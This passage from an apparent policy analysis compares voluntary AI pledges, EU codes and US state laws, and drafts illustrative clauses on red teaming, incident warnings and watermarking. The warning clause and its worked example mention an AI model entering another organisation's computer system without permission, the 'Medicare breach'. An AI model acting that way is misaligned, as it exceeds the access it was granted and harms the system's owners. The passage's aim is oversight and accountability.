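### Marks on AI-generated content

The EU has a second voluntary code to help companies comply with the rules on marking. It covers text, audio, images and video, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes a layered approach that includes digitally signed metadata. Tech Jacks Solutions' *EU AI Act Article 50 Transparency Code Finalized* (2026) identifies the other main layer as an invisible watermark. Signatories promise both, whereas the White House clause allowed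 "provenance and/or watermarking".

Signed metadata would also help LinkedIn recognise Meta's images. Meta signed the code, but the one Meta AI file in Rijsbosch and colleagues' September 2026 test still had plain metadata. This suggests that Meta had not yet changed all its products, though a single file doesn't prove that it was ignoring the code.

California's AI Transparency Act applies to image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must embed a hidden mark, let users add a visible one, and offer a free public detector. In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS found no dedicated public detector at seven companies. The law may not cover all seven, but the finding suggests that a clear duty does not immediately lead companies to release detectors. From January 2027, large platforms must also tell users when a file carries provenance data, which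 the White House clause did not require.

### Who signed the EU codes

The companies did not all accept the same parts of the two codes. The table combines the signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) with the examples the Commission gave for the marking code.

| Company | General-purpose code | Marking code, section for AI providers |
|---|---|---|
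| Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | All three chapters | Signed |
| Amazon, IBM | All three chapters | Not among the examples |
| xAI | Safety and Security only | Not among the examples |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |

Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the general-purpose code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). A year later, Meta signed the marking code. PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* points out that these positions don't conflict, because the codes support different parts of the Act.

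The AI Act binds Meta and xAI whether they sign or not. xAI must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright rules, and Meta must do the same for all its duties. Outsiders will therefore find it harder to compare these two companies with the signatories, which have at least agreed to the same detailed text.

### What companies still decide for themselves

Under all three state laws, a company sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and chooses its own safeguards. The laws penalise it for breaking its own framework. This makes the framework a more serious promise than it was under the Seoul commitments, but also gives the company a reason to promise less. A lawyer who reads "we will halt development" now has to consider a fine, and might suggest "we may consider halting development" instead.

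The laws limit this only by requiring a company that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. xAI and Google DeepMind weakened parts of their frameworks in 2025 without clear justification. SB 53 would require them to justify such changes, but it sets no standard for a good justification.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law foundational but limited. Both criticisms seem fair, although the law's ban on materially false statements gives whistleblowers a specific violation to report.

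### Proposals for better pledges

A law takes time to pass and applies only within its jurisdiction, so governments will probably keep asking companies for pledges. Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for drafting them. A pledge should state precisely its goal and what evidence would show success. It should target particular companies or one layer of the industry, such as those that train models. And the public should be able to verify it, for example through a report from each company six months after signing. They suggest that the report explain what the company changed because of the pledge, since a company could otherwise take credit for work it was already doing.

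They find that a later White House pledge, the 2024 commitments against image-based sexual abuse, adopted some of this advice and gave different duties to different organisations. Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects web pages, promised to source its data responsibly, while OpenAI and other developers also promised to test whether their models produce such images. The separate duties made it clear that the promise about model output did not apply to Common Crawl, which has no such model.

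The Brennan Center focuses more on who checks compliance. It recommends that a future elections accord require detailed progress reports and that signatories pay into a common fund for independent audits. A board of experts from universities and civil society would supervise the auditors. Civil society groups would also help draft the accord and regularly evaluate the companies.

The common fund would solve a problem that remains in Illinois, where each company will choose and pay its own auditor. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, but a strict auditor may still lose next year's contract. New York makes large developers share the cost of the office that administers its law, so pooled payment is workable. The EU involved outside groups in drafting its general-purpose AI code. According to the European Commission, the code's chairs planned workshops for civil society on the third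 draft.

### Three clauses redrafted

The following clauses illustrate how the White House pledge could apply these lessons. No government or company has proposed them, and their numbers are open to debate. A pledge can't stop a company from breaking its word, so the test of each draft is whether a company could have acted as it did and still claimed to comply with the new wording.

#### Red teaming

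| Element | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Who | Every signatory that trains and releases a generative model |
| Trigger | The first day that the public or paying customers can use a new or updated model, whatever the company calls the release |
| Act | Experts, including at least two from outside the company, try to elicit harm in each listed area. A test in one area does not count for another. Benchmarks, bounties, public contests and penetration tests do not count |
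| Date | Whoever approves the release receives the results at least five working days earlier |
| Evidence | On release day, the company publishes who tested which version, for how long, in which areas and with what results, and when the approver received those results |
| Exceptions | The company may skip an area that the model's abilities make irrelevant, if it explains why. If the model is weaker in every listed area than one it has already reported on, it may publish a short comparison. It may withhold details that would help an attacker, but must note that it did so |

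Cohere could not have cited its entry in a public contest, and Adobe could not have cited penetration testing. Adobe could still have skipped biological weapons for an image generator, but it would have had to test for discrimination. Inflection, which was only "exploring" the use of independent experts, would have been in clear breach as soon as it released a new model. Meta could not have substituted its cyber tests for self-replication tests.

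Google would have had to publish its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro on the day of the "experimental" release, and OpenAI would have had to publish at least a short comparison for GPT-4.1.

The draft would have helped only partly with GPT-4o. It would still have allowed a week of tests, but OpenAI would have had to leave five working days between the results and the launch. The draft would not have changed the order of events for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI's staff used widely before outsiders had finished testing it. A drafter who worries about internal accidents could add broad internal use to the trigger. The draft also would not have stopped Anthropic from leaving out the UK AI Security Institute, because it doesn't name particular testers. Leaving testers unnamed seems right for a pledge that companies sign in many countries.

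#### Information sharing

| Element | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Who | Every signatory that develops generative models or runs AI agents |
| Trigger | The company has good reason to believe that a flaw in its model affects another company's model, that its model entered someone else's computer system without permission, or that a model has a new ability that could help cause mass harm |
| Act | It privately warns those who can reduce the danger: the other developer, the owner of the system, or a contact whom each participating government has named |
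| Date | A short warning within 72 hours and a fuller account within 30 days |
| Evidence | Each year, the company publishes how many warnings of each type it sent and received, and the typical delay. An auditor compares the numbers with recipients' records |
| Exceptions | The company may leave out details that a law or contract protects or that would help an attacker. It may delay warnings to others if a government asks for this in writing |

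OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August 2026. Under this draft, Australia would have received a short warning by 15 August, at least 26 days before OpenAI's actual email. The warning would have gone to a named contact instead of a public tip line. The draft would not have helped during the weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach.

A clause that copied the state laws' definition of an incident would probably have missed this case, so the draft uses their 72-hour deadline but not their definition.

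Joining a government consortium would no longer count as sharing, because the company would have to warn somebody. Cohere would hear about a jailbreak that also worked on its model, even though it does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum. The yearly figures would also show whether Meta sends as many warnings as Anthropic, although a company that sent fewer because it had fewer flaws to report would look worse than it should.

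The draft would still have let Anthropic and OpenAI tell the US government about the encryption weaknesses before anyone else, if officials asked for this in writing. The companies could also have kept the dates secret, since only the auditor would need to see them.

#### Marking AI-generated content

| Element | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Who | Developers whose services generate realistic images, video or audio; separately, platforms where people share them |
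| Trigger | For developers, every such file that their services produce. For platforms, every upload that carries a mark in an agreed format |
| Act | Developers attach signed metadata in an open format, add an invisible watermark and offer a free public detector. Platforms keep the metadata and show a label beside the post |
| Date | Six months after signing; from launch for any later product |
| Evidence | An independent laboratory publishes yearly results for each watermark and detector on a shared list of edits, and for each platform on a set of marked uploads |
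| Exceptions | Minor edits, such as colour correction. Platforms may remove a post instead of labelling it. Companies without a relevant product report "not applicable" |

A company could no longer postpone marking by leaving its system unfinished. OpenAI signed in July 2023, so it would have had to mark its images with both metadata and a watermark by January 2024. It added a watermark only in May 2026, using Google's technology. It is unclear whether Google would have shared that technology two years earlier, so the deadline might have been too strict for some companies. A drafter could allow more time for the watermark and still set an end date.

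Meta could not have relied on a plain tag that LinkedIn did not read, and Instagram could not have labelled only 15 of 105 test images. Meta's detector might still have failed on cropped images, but the laboratory's results would have shown this without reporters having to test it. Anthropic would have reported "not applicable" and received neither credit nor blame.

The draft does not cover images made by a Stability AI model running on another company's website, because they do not come from Stability AI's own service. Extending the duty to downloadable models would be harder, since anyone who downloads a model may be able to remove the code that marks its images.

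### Objections to precise clauses

The most obvious drawback of a precise pledge is that fewer companies may sign it. Meta signed the loosely worded White House and Seoul pledges but refused to sign the EU's detailed code for general-purpose models. Only seven of the 16 White House signatories are on the Commission's list of companies that signed the code, though some of the others, such as Palantir, may have no model that the code covers.

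But Meta signed the marking code despite its detail, and the code had 190 signatories according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. Companies also benefit from signing the codes. According to the European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), the Commission promises to focus enforcement on whether signatories follow the marking code, which makes their obligations more predictable. A pledge with no law behind it can't offer this benefit, so a precise one would probably lose some signatories.

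That loss may be worth accepting, because a refusal to sign a clear text reveals much more than a signature on a vague one. Drafters could also let companies sign individual clauses, much as xAI signed one chapter of the EU code, and publish which clauses each company refused. Audits can be politically feasible too. Illinois's bill passed the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

Precise text can also become outdated. A threshold of 10^26 operations may miss dangerous models as developers learn to get more from the same computing power. This is a good reason to keep technical numbers out of a pledge that is hard to amend. It is a weaker reason to leave out fixed deadlines and recipients, because a rule to warn a victim within 72 hours does not depend on how companies train their models.

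The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) takes a similar approach, leaving out key performance indicators and making the reporting commitments more precise. The illustrative clauses likewise let testers choose their methods. The lists of risk areas and image edits could go in an annex that signatories and outside experts review every year.

Schuett and colleagues warned that detailed rules encourage box-ticking, and the redrafted red-teaming clause could do the same. A company could hire two mediocre experts, give them an afternoon and publish the required details. It would comply, but readers would see the experts' names and hours, and could compare them with another company's six-month programme. Some companies would probably still do the minimum, so the clause needs people to read the reports and complain, such as the independent auditors the Brennan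 Center proposes.

Security is the best reason to keep public reports vague, but it does not require a vague promise. The three state laws let developers redact trade secrets and information that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A company that redacts must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. In Illinois, the auditor will be able to read that version, though if necessary only on the company's premises and without taking notes. A company could abuse the trade-secret exception to hide an embarrassing result, but it would have to justify the redaction publicly and, in Illinois, show the auditor the missing passage.
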